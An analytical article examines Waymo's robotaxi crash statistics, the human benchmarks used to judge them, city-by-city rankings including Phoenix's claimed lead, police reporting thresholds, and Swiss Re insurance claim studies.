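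The two adjustments to the human crash rate make less difference than readers might expect. These figures are approximate because they apply the 2024 effect of location weighting (29%) to the 2026 results.

| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Human rate | Waymo lower by |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without location weighting | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the underreporting correction | 2.56 | 74% |
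| Without either | 1.99 | 66% |

The injury figure also calls for caution because some Waymo cars are empty when they crash, so there is no passenger to injure. In 167 driverless crashes in the federal data, Jang found that someone was hurt in 44% of those with a passenger in the automated car, but in only 14% of those without one. If all of Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as the ones with passengers, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04, still 72% below the human rate. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This makes the airbag result more convincing than the injury result.

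The 95% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself is a better guide to the danger to Waymo's passengers than to the danger to everyone else. Only 13 of the 80 airbag crashes, or 16%, involved an airbag in the Waymo, compared with about 66% for human-driven cars, as calculated from the human rates. A likely explanation is that other vehicles often run into the back of a Waymo, which tends to set off the airbags of the car behind.

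The serious-injury result depends on three crashes. An exact calculation for such a small count puts the true reduction between about 85% and 99%. Each missing police report that turned out to describe a serious injury would lower the estimated reduction by almost two percentage points.

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a useful comparison. Scanlon and colleagues estimated that a system with a quarter of the human fatal-crash rate would need about 349 million miles to have a good chance of showing the difference. Waymo instead cites its simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are the company's tests of its own software and are much weaker evidence than miles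 on the road.

A lower crash rate per mile could still mean more crashes in total if robotaxis added a lot of traffic, for instance by driving empty between rides. Waymo says total driving would have to grow by more than 80% for that to happen, but this understates the increase needed. At 18% of the human injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before total injuries rose.

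### Results by crash type

Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from fewer collisions between vehicles at intersections. The table covers the main crash types and omits a few small ones.

| Injury crashes | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
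| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Sideswipes and other lateral crashes | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes are the main exception. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of the injury crashes expected at the human rate. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deploys is 41% lower than the human rate.

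Waymo's chart combines rear-ending another car with being rear-ended, which probably explains most of the weaker result, since better software has only a limited effect on how often other drivers hit the car from behind. Human drivers rear-end others as often as they are rear-ended, so a fleet that never hit the car in front but was rear-ended at the usual rate would have a rate 50% lower, very close to Waymo's 48% reduction. The IIHS study also found that Waymo's cars seldom strike others from behind.

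The pedestrian and cyclist results depend on the benchmark far more than the others do. Waymo's method predicts 65 injury crashes with cyclists over 271.3 million miles, or 0.24 per million miles. The human rate in the IIHS study was about 0.05 per million miles, even though it included crashes without injuries. At that rate, human drivers would have about 14 cyclist crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's nine would be about a third lower. The same calculation for pedestrians gives a reduction of about 69% instead of 93%.

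The IIHS figures cover whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk or cycle, so they are probably too low for the streets Waymo uses. Waymo's figures for human drivers are higher because they give more weight to San Francisco and other dense districts and include an estimate of unreported injuries. Waymo very likely injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers would on those streets, but the size of the reduction is less certain than its precise-looking percentages suggest. The uncertainty is even greater for cyclists.

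### The papers behind the figures

Waymo's first study of this kind covered too few miles to show much. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, covered one million miles with no reported injuries and found two collisions comparable to those in a national database of crashes serious enough to need a tow truck.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) extended the record to 7.1 million miles through October 2023 and used the new county benchmarks. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 0.41 per million miles, 85% lower than the human rate of 2.80. Its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. The results for crashes with any property damage or injury were inconclusive because they changed with the choice of human benchmark.

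The injury result was fragile, because 0.41 per million over that distance is three crashes. According to Jang, the published version of the study gave an 80% reduction, and one more crash would account for the difference.

The next major paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the 56.7 million miles Waymo had driven through January 2025. It divided crashes into 11 types and tested airbag deployments and serious injuries for the first time. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower than the human benchmark, with an interval from 87% to 99%. No crash type showed a statistically significant increase. The paper did not find a significant reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes, but the 2026 data show one.

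The overall reductions have since changed little. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes, the same as in September 2026. Every release includes all the earlier miles, so the matching figures are weaker confirmation than results from separate sets of miles would be.

### The company as its own judge

Waymo has a strong commercial interest in a good result. Its employees wrote the benchmark paper and the crash studies, and they decide which outcomes to publish. The company also supplies the mileage data.

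Waymo has changed which outcomes it publishes in ways that make its record look better. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from its safety page, leaving them only in a download file. That September it announced that it would stop comparing crashes with any property damage or injury. The 2023 paper had found the smallest advantage or no clear one on these two outcomes. Waymo has since added airbag deployment in its own cars, which shows a 95% reduction.

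Waymo gave good reasons for both removals. California's police data omit many crashes without injuries, which makes the human rate there too low. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report crashes with no injuries and damage of $1,000 or less unless only one vehicle was involved or the automated vehicle struck something. No database of human drivers' crashes follows such a rule. Still, the main page does not show how Waymo does on ordinary police-reported crashes. The IIHS study provides some of that information.

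The best defence of Waymo's comparison is how much data the company publishes. Its files give the federal report number for every crash, so anyone can look up the original report, and show which outcomes each crash counts toward. They also include dates and locations that NHTSA withholds. Another file gives Waymo's miles, human crashes and human miles for each half-square-mile cell, which is enough to recalculate the weighted benchmark. The methods have also passed peer review, though reviewers do not normally recount the crashes or audit the mileage.

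Waymo credits Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, two outsiders who used this material, with prompting some of the changes it made in October 2024. In that release, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added several crashes to its total. It also introduced the location weighting, which favoured Waymo. Three months later, it corrected a download file that had failed to mark eight crashes as injury crashes. The error had not affected the published rates.

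Some of the inputs remain out of reach:

- Outsiders cannot verify the total mileage or how Waymo divides it among the cells.
- They cannot see the video that staff use to look for airbags in other vehicles.
- They also have to trust the company to report every crash it must, although NHTSA can investigate if it suspects otherwise.

Mileage is the most important of these, but a modest error would make little difference. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%. Its cars would match human drivers' injury crash rate only if they had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million.

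*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) is a partly independent source for San Francisco. It used mileage that companies had reported to California's utilities regulator, including about one million driverless miles from Waymo. Misleading a regulator carries more risk than exaggerating on a website, but Waymo's figures still came from Waymo.

The IIHS study comes closest to an independent replication. It found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81%, without either of Waymo's adjustments, but it relied on Waymo's mileage and crash accounts and did not test the location weighting.

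Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56% of the human share. About four fifths of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. The pattern fits the company's large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but the mix of crash types doesn't measure how often its cars crash.

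## Whether Phoenix really ranks first

In the IIHS study, Phoenix had the lowest robotaxi crash rate and the widest gap with human drivers, as ABC15 claimed. But its lead over Los Angeles is too small to be meaningful, and its lead over San Francisco is due in large part to how San Francisco police handle minor crashes. In Waymo's newer and larger dataset, Phoenix doesn't rank first on either measure for any of the four outcomes.

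### The IIHS rates by city

The table gives the rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated for police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The intervals come from the formula used above to compare Waymo with human drivers.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 83% lower |
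| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 36% to 87% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 56% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 74% lower to 4 times as high |

Phoenix has the lowest robotaxi crash rate of the four cities and the widest gap between robotaxi and human crash rates, so ABC15's summary matches these figures. Phoenix also has the highest human crash rate of the four, which matters at least as much to the size of the gap as how Waymo's cars performed there.

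### How much of the order is chance

Phoenix has the lowest robotaxi crash rate, but Los Angeles would have ranked first, with a rate of 0.97, if it had recorded five crashes instead of six.

Comparing two robotaxi fleets involves more uncertainty than comparing one fleet with millions of human drivers, because both crash counts are small. If one city had *a* crashes and the other had *b*, the usual approximation finds the two ends of the interval by dividing and multiplying the rate ratio by:

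e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

For Phoenix and Los Angeles, the rate ratio is 1.10 divided by 1.16, or 0.95. The sum of 1/31 and 1/6 is 0.199, and its square root is 0.446. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.874, and e^0.874 is 2.40. Dividing and multiplying 0.95 by 2.40 gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.3, so Waymo's true crash rate in Phoenix could be less than half its rate in Los Angeles or more than double it. If the true difference were the observed 5%, establishing it would take roughly 2,600 crashes in each city.

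San Francisco has more crashes to compare. Waymo's Phoenix rate was 0.70 times its San Francisco rate, with an interval from about 0.4 to 1.2. Phoenix's underlying rate may well have been lower, but 31 and 25 crashes are too few to be sure.

The formula works badly for Austin, which had only two crashes, but a simpler calculation is enough. At Phoenix's rate, Waymo's cars in Austin would have had about 0.6 crashes on average over their 555,000 miles, with about a one in eight chance of two or more. Austin's last place could therefore easily be due to chance. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Teoh said there was too little Austin data for a fully accurate comparison.

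Timing could explain part of the difference between cities, since Phoenix's total includes earlier years when Waymo's software was less mature. In 2024, the only year with data for all four cities, Phoenix still had the lowest rate, at 0.96, compared with 1.19 in Los Angeles and 1.41 in San Francisco, but the differences were again small enough to be due to chance.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers treated doubtful cases. Across all companies, they found seven crashes in Los Angeles that were or might be police-reportable, but they were confident about only two. So at most two of Waymo's six driverless crashes there can have been definite cases, while at least ten of its 31 in Phoenix must have been.

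If the researchers had counted only definite cases, Los Angeles would have had at most two crashes (0.39 per million miles) and Phoenix at least ten (0.35). Phoenix would have kept its lead only with exactly those counts, because every other combination that fits the published totals gives Los Angeles the lower rate.

KJZZ asked Kidd why the results were better in Phoenix than elsewhere. He replied that the study had only 64 Waymo crashes across all the cities. He said "we can't put any strength behind a claim like that" about the idea that the cars operate better in Phoenix than in Austin or San Francisco.

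His caution applies to the robotaxi rates. Chance is a much weaker explanation for why the gap between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers differs between Phoenix and San Francisco. Relative to local human drivers, Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 0.36 times its rate in San Francisco, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.62. The gap in these records is therefore almost certainly wider in Phoenix than in San Francisco, though not necessarily wider than in Los Angeles. The main reason is that the recorded human crash rate is nearly twice as high in Phoenix as in San Francisco. If San Francisco's police leave more crashes out of their records than Phoenix's do, the records could show a wider gap in Phoenix even if Waymo's safety advantage is no larger there.

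### Arizona's reporting threshold

Phoenix's human crash rate may be high partly because Arizona has a low threshold for police reports. Teoh and colleagues put it at $300 of property damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. A lower threshold would add more minor human crashes to Arizona's records and make Waymo look better there by comparison.

The $300 figure appears to be wrong. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-667. Written accident report; definition*, an officer who investigates a crash must write a full report if it caused an injury, a death or more than $2,000 of damage, or led to a citation. For other crashes, the officer completes only part of the report.

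Arizona's damage threshold for crash reports was already $1,000 in Justia's *2005 Arizona Revised Statutes*, and the Arizona House of Representatives' bill summary *SB 1223* describes the later increase to $2,000. The Phoenix Police Department's *Traffic Accident Investigation* (2021) uses the higher figure, so it was in force by August 2021, near the start of the study period. Under that order, officers generally don't have to write a crash report for damage of $2,000 or less on a public road if nobody is hurt and they issue no citation, but they are supposed to write a report if they are unsure of the amount.

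Arizona's legal threshold was therefore probably higher than California's and Texas's during the study. On its own, a higher threshold would lower Phoenix's recorded human crash rate and make Waymo's advantage there look smaller, so it cannot explain why Phoenix has so many recorded crashes. Other police departments around Phoenix may treat small crashes differently.

### San Francisco's missing minor crashes

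Police practice in San Francisco is a better explanation. Under *DGO9.02 "Vehicle Crashes"*, a San Francisco Police Department general order, officers need not investigate or report most crashes that cause only property damage. The exceptions include hit-and-runs, suspected drunk driving and damage to city property. Officers who arrive at an ordinary crash without injuries are supposed to tell the drivers that the department does not report such crashes, and to write a report only if someone insists.

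The same order requires a report on every autonomous-vehicle crash, with or without an injury. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers using only San Francisco police records would therefore give a badly distorted result. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their robotaxi crash data from federal reports.

The Waymo count includes any crash that a reasonable person would have reported. In San Francisco, a human driver can report a crash that badly dented a door, and it may still not appear in the state database. The same crash would be counted if it involved a Waymo, which makes Waymo's advantage in the city look too small.

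The human crash data fit this explanation. The next table splits the IIHS human rates by whether police recorded an injury or death.

| Human-driven vehicles per million miles | Injury or death | No recorded injury | Share with injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 3.28 | 29% |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.26 | 44% |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.04 | 41% |

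Drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco have almost the same rate of injury crashes, but the rate of crashes without a recorded injury is nearly three times as high in Phoenix. Differences in driving could explain some of that gap, but it is hard to see why they would lead to so many more crashes without injuries and hardly any more with them. Phoenix is also not unusual for Arizona, where 68% of all recorded crashes involved only property damage, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Arizona Motor Vehicle Crash Facts 2024* (2025).

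San Francisco's figures also cover Oakland and other cities with their own police departments, so one department's order cannot fully explain the figures. But Waymo points out that minor crashes are missing from police records across California.

The size of Waymo's advantage in Phoenix depends a lot on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's crash rate there is 76% lower than Phoenix's human rate of 4.63. By a rough calculation, it would be 54% lower than San Francisco's human rate of 2.40. Changing the human rate would therefore shrink the gap by more than 20 percentage points, with no change in how the robotaxis drove.

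The other calculation assumes that every city has the same ratio of non-injury to injury crashes as Phoenix. This raises the human rate to 4.38 in San Francisco and 5.98 in Los Angeles. Waymo's advantage would become 64% in San Francisco and 81% in Los Angeles, putting Los Angeles ahead of Phoenix. The assumption is crude, because the mix of crashes surely varies between cities, but it shows that a plausible correction for reporting is enough to move Phoenix out of first place.

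### A sudden change in the mileage figures

The human rates also depend on federal mileage estimates that changed abruptly in 2024. In Phoenix, the estimated miles on ordinary streets fell by 18% in a year, while the number of vehicles in crashes fell by less than 1%. The human crash rate therefore rose from 4.56 to 5.55. In San Francisco, estimated mileage rose by more than a quarter and the human rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03.

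Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how states report mileage. The Arizona Department of Transportation's preliminary estimate is that driving across the state, including on freeways, fell by 6.6% that year. Such a large drop in Phoenix with almost no change in crashes is suspicious, although people there could have cut their driving much more than other Arizonans did.

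The two jumps increase Waymo's advantage in Phoenix and reduce it in San Francisco. If human mileage in both cities had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's overall advantage would be 75% in Phoenix and 41% in San Francisco. The possible error therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the two cities.

### Injury crashes in the IIHS data

Injury crashes are a fairer basis for comparing cities because police record them more consistently. The large differences in the IIHS figures mostly disappear when only injury crashes are counted.

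| Crashes with an injury or death | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 7 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 82% |
| Los Angeles | 2 | 0.39 | 1.75 | 78% |
| San Francisco | 5 | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% |
| Austin | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 100% |

The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco shrinks from 41 percentage points to 6. One more injury crash in Phoenix and one fewer in San Francisco would have reversed their order. Austin technically ranks first, with no injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 0.8 over the same distance.

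These counts are too small to show that the gaps are equal, but they do show that Phoenix's clear lead over San Francisco comes almost entirely from crashes in which nobody was hurt. Those are also the crashes that the two cities record most differently.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than three times as far in Phoenix as it had there during the whole IIHS study period, and 13 times as far in Los Angeles, so comparisons between cities are now much more reliable. Each cell in the table gives Waymo's crash rate, then the human rate, then the percentage by which Waymo's is lower.

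| | Any reported injury | Airbag in any vehicle | Airbag in the Waymo | Serious injury or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 (71%) | 0.30 / 1.32 (77%) | 0.08 / 0.92 (92%) | 0.01 / 0.10 (90%) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 (65%) | 0.28 / 1.23 (77%) | 0.00 / 1.00 (100%) | 0.00 / 0.15 (100%) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 (90%) | 0.32 / 1.93 (84%) | 0.06 / 1.13 (95%) | 0.02 / 0.39 (94%) |
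| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 (84%) | 0.24 / 2.32 (90%) | 0.05 / 1.95 (98%) | 0.00 / 0.17 (100%) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 (87%) | 0.23 / 2.77 (92%) | Not given | 0.00 / 0.22 (100%) |

Phoenix's best result is its injury crash rate of 0.56, just behind Austin's 0.52. It has the second-highest rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and the highest rate of crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo.

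Phoenix's claim to first place looks even weaker when Waymo's cars are compared with local human drivers. The gap between them in Phoenix is the second narrowest of the five cities for injury crashes and the narrowest for the other three outcomes, although Los Angeles is practically level with it on airbag deployments in any vehicle. Waymo's cars in Phoenix still do far better than local human drivers on all four outcomes.

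Serious-injury crashes are too rare to rank the cities by. The rates correspond to one such crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in the other three cities.

### Which of these differences are real

Waymo's percentages and mileage imply 52 injury crashes in Phoenix, 58 in Los Angeles, 55 in San Francisco, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. The next table uses the same test as before to compare Waymo's Phoenix rate with its rates in the other cities. A ratio below 1 means Phoenix had the lower rate.

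| Phoenix compared with | Ratio of Waymo's injury crash rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.65 | 0.45–0.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.85 | 0.58–1.24 |
| Austin | 1.08 | 0.56–2.07 |
| Atlanta | 0.70 | 0.32–1.53 |

Of the four comparisons, only the one with Los Angeles rules out equal rates. Waymo's injury crash rate was 35% lower in Phoenix, and the true difference is probably between 5% and 55%. This is much better evidence than the IIHS figures for the same two cities. But making four comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by accident. A standard correction for this widens the range to about 59% lower to 5% higher, which narrowly includes equal rates.

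Easier streets may also explain some of Phoenix's advantage, since human drivers there have fewer injury crashes per mile than those in Los Angeles. Dividing each Waymo rate by the local human rate reduces Phoenix's advantage over Los Angeles from 35% to 17%, and zero is well within the interval. Waymo's cars probably injure people less often per mile in Phoenix than in Los Angeles, but this does not show that they drive better there.

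For crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, Waymo's rates in the five cities range only from 0.23 to 0.32, and chance could explain all the differences. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in the Waymo itself may be an exception. Phoenix had seven of these and Los Angeles had none, though it would have had about five at Phoenix's rate. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But this is the most striking of many possible comparisons, so it is a reason to watch the two cities and doesn't prove that Los Angeles is better.

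### Why San Francisco moves from near the bottom to the top

San Francisco's gap is less than half as wide as Phoenix's in the IIHS figures for all police-reportable crashes, but it is the widest of any city's in Waymo's injury figures. A change in how Waymo's cars performed does not explain this, because in both analyses Waymo's injury crash rate rises from Phoenix to San Francisco to Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are a little more than twice the IIHS rates in each of these cities, mainly because the company counts minor injury crashes that the IIHS researchers excluded.

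Only the human benchmarks change. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is much lower in Phoenix (1.95) than in San Francisco (6.71), whereas the IIHS rate is slightly higher in Phoenix (1.36) than in San Francisco (1.28). Waymo's correction for unreported injuries does not cause this reversal, because it raises every city's rate by the same 47%.

Applying that correction to the IIHS human rates makes the two benchmarks easier to compare. The next table shows both alongside Waymo's injury crash rates through June 2026.

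| | Waymo rate | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo lower by | IIHS human rate, corrected | Waymo lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.99 | 72% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 2.57 | 66% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.88 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 2.11 | 75% |

The benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which makes the results there more trustworthy. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about 3.6 times as high as the IIHS one. With the corrected IIHS rates, San Francisco drops from first of these four cities to last, even though the robotaxi crashes are the same. Austin then ranks first, so Phoenix still does not.

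Most of the disagreement probably comes from the benchmarks covering different areas. The IIHS rate is an average for the whole San Francisco urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives the most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most.

Waymo's weighted benchmark suits a taxi fleet better than the other one, although Waymo produced it and a factor of 3.6 is large enough that it should be checked independently. San Francisco's gap would be no wider than Phoenix's only if the benchmark were nearly three times too high, which would require the dense districts to be much less dangerous than Waymo calculates. San Francisco therefore probably has a wider gap than Phoenix on injury crashes.

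The national correction for unreported injuries could also distort these gaps. If San Francisco drivers report a larger share of injury crashes than Phoenix drivers do, San Francisco's true gap is somewhat narrower than 90% and Phoenix's somewhat wider than 71%.

### Dashcam evidence on human drivers

Dashboard cameras can help settle which city's human drivers crash more, because they record crashes whether or not anyone calls the police. A study by Nexar, which sells such cameras, covered more than 278 million miles of driving in 11 large US cities, according to Streetsblog USA. The cameras recorded 4,584 collisions, or about 16 per million miles. That is roughly four times the police-reported human rate in the IIHS study, as expected if the cameras also catch small bumps.

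In the camera data, Phoenix had the fewest collisions per mile of the 11 cities. San Francisco had the second most, after Philadelphia, and Los Angeles had the fourth most. The order of Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco is reversed in the IIHS police records, where Phoenix is highest and San Francisco lowest. In Waymo's injury benchmark, as in the camera data, Phoenix is the lowest of the three and San Francisco the highest.

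Nexar's customers are not a random sample of drivers, and the company has an interest in showing that its data are useful. Its figures also include freeways, which both robotaxi analyses exclude. Streetsblog USA suggests that Phoenix ranks so well because of its many freeways and highway-style roads, where cars can travel for miles without meeting cross traffic.

Freeways alone are unlikely to explain the order, though. In the police data behind Waymo's benchmarks, excluding freeways raised the human crash rate much more in San Francisco than in the Phoenix area, so San Francisco would probably look even worse compared with Phoenix without them. The dashcam study is further evidence that Phoenix's high human rate in the IIHS study reflects fuller police records rather than worse driving.

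### Streets, speeds and weather

Phoenix's streets seem to produce fewer crashes than San Francisco's, but Phoenix has more airbag crashes relative to injury crashes. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 68 airbag crashes for every 100 injury crashes in Phoenix and 29 in San Francisco. Faster traffic in Phoenix is one likely reason. Another is that San Francisco has more pedestrians and cyclists, whom a car can injure without setting off an airbag.

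The federal crash reports show a similar pattern. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues judged 33% of the reported robotaxi crashes in Phoenix possibly police-reportable, compared with 19% in San Francisco and 13% in Los Angeles. The share rose with the posted speed limit, from 18% on streets of 25 mph or less to 44% on roads above 45 mph. The study does not give speed limits by city, but 88% of Cruise's driverless crashes, most of which were in San Francisco, happened on streets of 25 mph or less. The figure was 48% for Waymo, which had nearly half of its crashes in Phoenix.

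Phoenix's streets may help explain why Waymo does well there on injuries and less well on airbag deployments. Wide streets with few pedestrians give a robotaxi fewer chances to hurt someone, but higher speeds make the collisions that do happen more violent. No published study has tested this explanation by comparing Waymo's cars on similar streets in different cities.

A low crash rate per mile does not make Phoenix safe overall. Streetsblog USA reports 12.4 traffic deaths per 100,000 residents there in 2020, compared with 3.4 in San Francisco. People in Phoenix drive more, which raises deaths per resident but not crashes per mile. Crashes at higher speeds are also more likely to kill.

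The data give little support to the idea that dry weather explains Arizona's good robotaxi results. Only 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Even if both were in San Francisco, removing them would lower the crash rate there only from 1.56 to 1.43, still above Phoenix's 1.10. Snow cannot explain the differences either, because none of the cities in Waymo's figures gets much of it.

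## Insurance claims and the choice of human comparison

Researchers can use insurance claims to compare robotaxis with human drivers without relying on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re has studied Waymo's claims twice in collaboration with Waymo. In 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo faced 88% fewer property damage claims per mile than human drivers and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The gap was almost as large when the researchers compared Waymo only with drivers of the newest cars.

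### What a liability claim measures

In both studies, Di Lillo and colleagues counted third-party liability claims, which people make when they want someone else's insurer to pay for their injury or damaged car. Fault therefore affects claim counts much more than crash rates. For example, a driver who runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi has little reason to claim against Waymo. Waymo does not publish its own view of who was at fault in its crashes, because fault is a legal question, and refers readers to the claims studies instead.

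This should make Waymo look better on claims than on crashes, because other vehicles often hit its cars while they are stopped. It also makes claims a closer measure of how well the cars drive.

Insurance claims include many crashes that police records miss. A San Francisco driver can ask the other driver's insurer to pay even if the police don't record the crash. Claims could therefore resolve much of the uncertainty about Phoenix and San Francisco, because local police practice would no longer affect the human rate. But the first study's main results combine Phoenix and San Francisco, and the second's add Los Angeles and Austin, so they don't show whether Phoenix ranks first.

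Some crashes never lead to a claim. Drivers may settle small ones privately, and someone who damages only their own car has no claim against anybody else. Claim counts also don't measure the size of claims, since a scratched bumper and a wrecked car each count once. People may be more willing to claim against a large company than against a private driver, which would raise Waymo's rate.

### The two Swiss Re studies

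The first study, which Waymo (2023) announced that September, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. It had no bodily injury claims, compared with 1.11 per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rates are imprecise because 0.78 claims per million miles over that distance is only three claims.

The second study, from 2024, appears to be the latest. Waymo's safety page still lists it as under peer review, and a June 2026 paper on insuring automated vehicles, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, still relies on it. The 2024 study covers less than a tenth of the driverless miles Waymo had driven by June 2026.

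| | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| First study, all insured drivers | 76% lower (29%–95%) | 100% lower (at least 13%) |
| Second study, all insured drivers | 88% lower (78%–94%) | 92% lower (74%–99%) |
| Second study, drivers of the newest cars | 86% lower (74%–93%) | 90% lower (68%–99%) |

The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the number of Waymo claims, which is an estimate for the second study. At the human rates in the first study, human drivers would have had about 82 property damage claims and 28 bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, so the published reductions imply roughly ten and two for Waymo. The bodily injury result is strong evidence of a large reduction, but two claims are too few to show that it is exactly 92%.

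The mileage figure for human drivers is the weakest part of the comparison. Insurers know how many claims their customers generate but have to estimate how far they drive, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* criticised the first study for relying on such estimates. A moderate error would not change the conclusion. If the insured drivers drove 25% farther than estimated, the 88% reduction would become 85%.

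The researchers matched human drivers to Waymo's service areas by home zip code, but people also drive outside the area where they live, often on freeways. Freeways are safer, so this probably lowers the human claim rate and makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

Swiss Re has a financial reason to measure risk accurately, which makes it a useful partner for Waymo. But the studies are not independent, because Waymo employees helped write both these and the company's crash studies. Outsiders cannot check the insurance claims against a public record, as they can with Waymo's federal crash reports.

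### What the newest cars show

The second human baseline covers cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which are more likely than older cars to have features such as automatic emergency braking. Comparing Waymo with this baseline tests whether its advantage comes mainly from having modern vehicles when many human drivers have older ones.

Waymo's property damage claim rate was 12% of the rate for all drivers and 14% of the rate for drivers of the newest cars. Dividing 12 by 14 shows that drivers of the newest cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims per mile than drivers overall. The same calculation gives about 20% fewer bodily injury claims. Both estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

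Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Even that part may not come entirely from the cars' technology, since people who buy new cars may also drive differently. But a 2021 car is no longer new, and a comparison with 2026 models might shrink Waymo's lead somewhat.

### Average drivers and attentive ones

The argument for using the average driver is that it measures the effect of robotaxis on roads as they are, with drunk, tired and distracted drivers included. If a robotaxi replaces a typical mile of that driving, the typical crash rate is the right comparison. Researchers have long judged safety features such as electronic stability control this way, and Waymo cites that precedent as its reason for using the average driver.

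The argument against comparing robotaxis with all human drivers is that many people don't consider a drunk driver an acceptable standard. When IIHS president David Harkey announced the institute's results, he acknowledged that the human drivers in them can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Teoh and colleagues distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive, and regard both as legitimate comparisons. They add that having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a robotaxi service "safe".

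Streetsblog goes further and calls the human standard far too low to accept. That is a reasonable view of what cities should aim for, but it doesn't affect whether Waymo's cars crash less often than the drivers around them.

In simulations, Waymo compares its software with a better driver, modelled as a person who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. It calls this model "NIEON", short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Waymo has no crash rate for such drivers on real roads because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records the miles that drunk drivers drive without crashing. Attention is even harder to measure because the same person can be attentive at one junction and looking at a phone at the next.

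A hypothetical example shows why the miles driven by impaired or distracted drivers matter. Suppose human drivers have 400 crashed vehicles over 100 million miles, or 4 per million, and impaired or distracted drivers account for 160 of them. If those drivers covered 10 million of the miles, everyone else had 240 crashed vehicles over 90 million miles, or 2.7 per million. If they covered 20 million, the rate for everyone else was 3.0. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 1.2 would be 70% below the average for all human drivers. It would be 55% below the rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers in the first case and 60% below it in the second, but no figure exists for how many miles impaired or distracted drivers actually cover.

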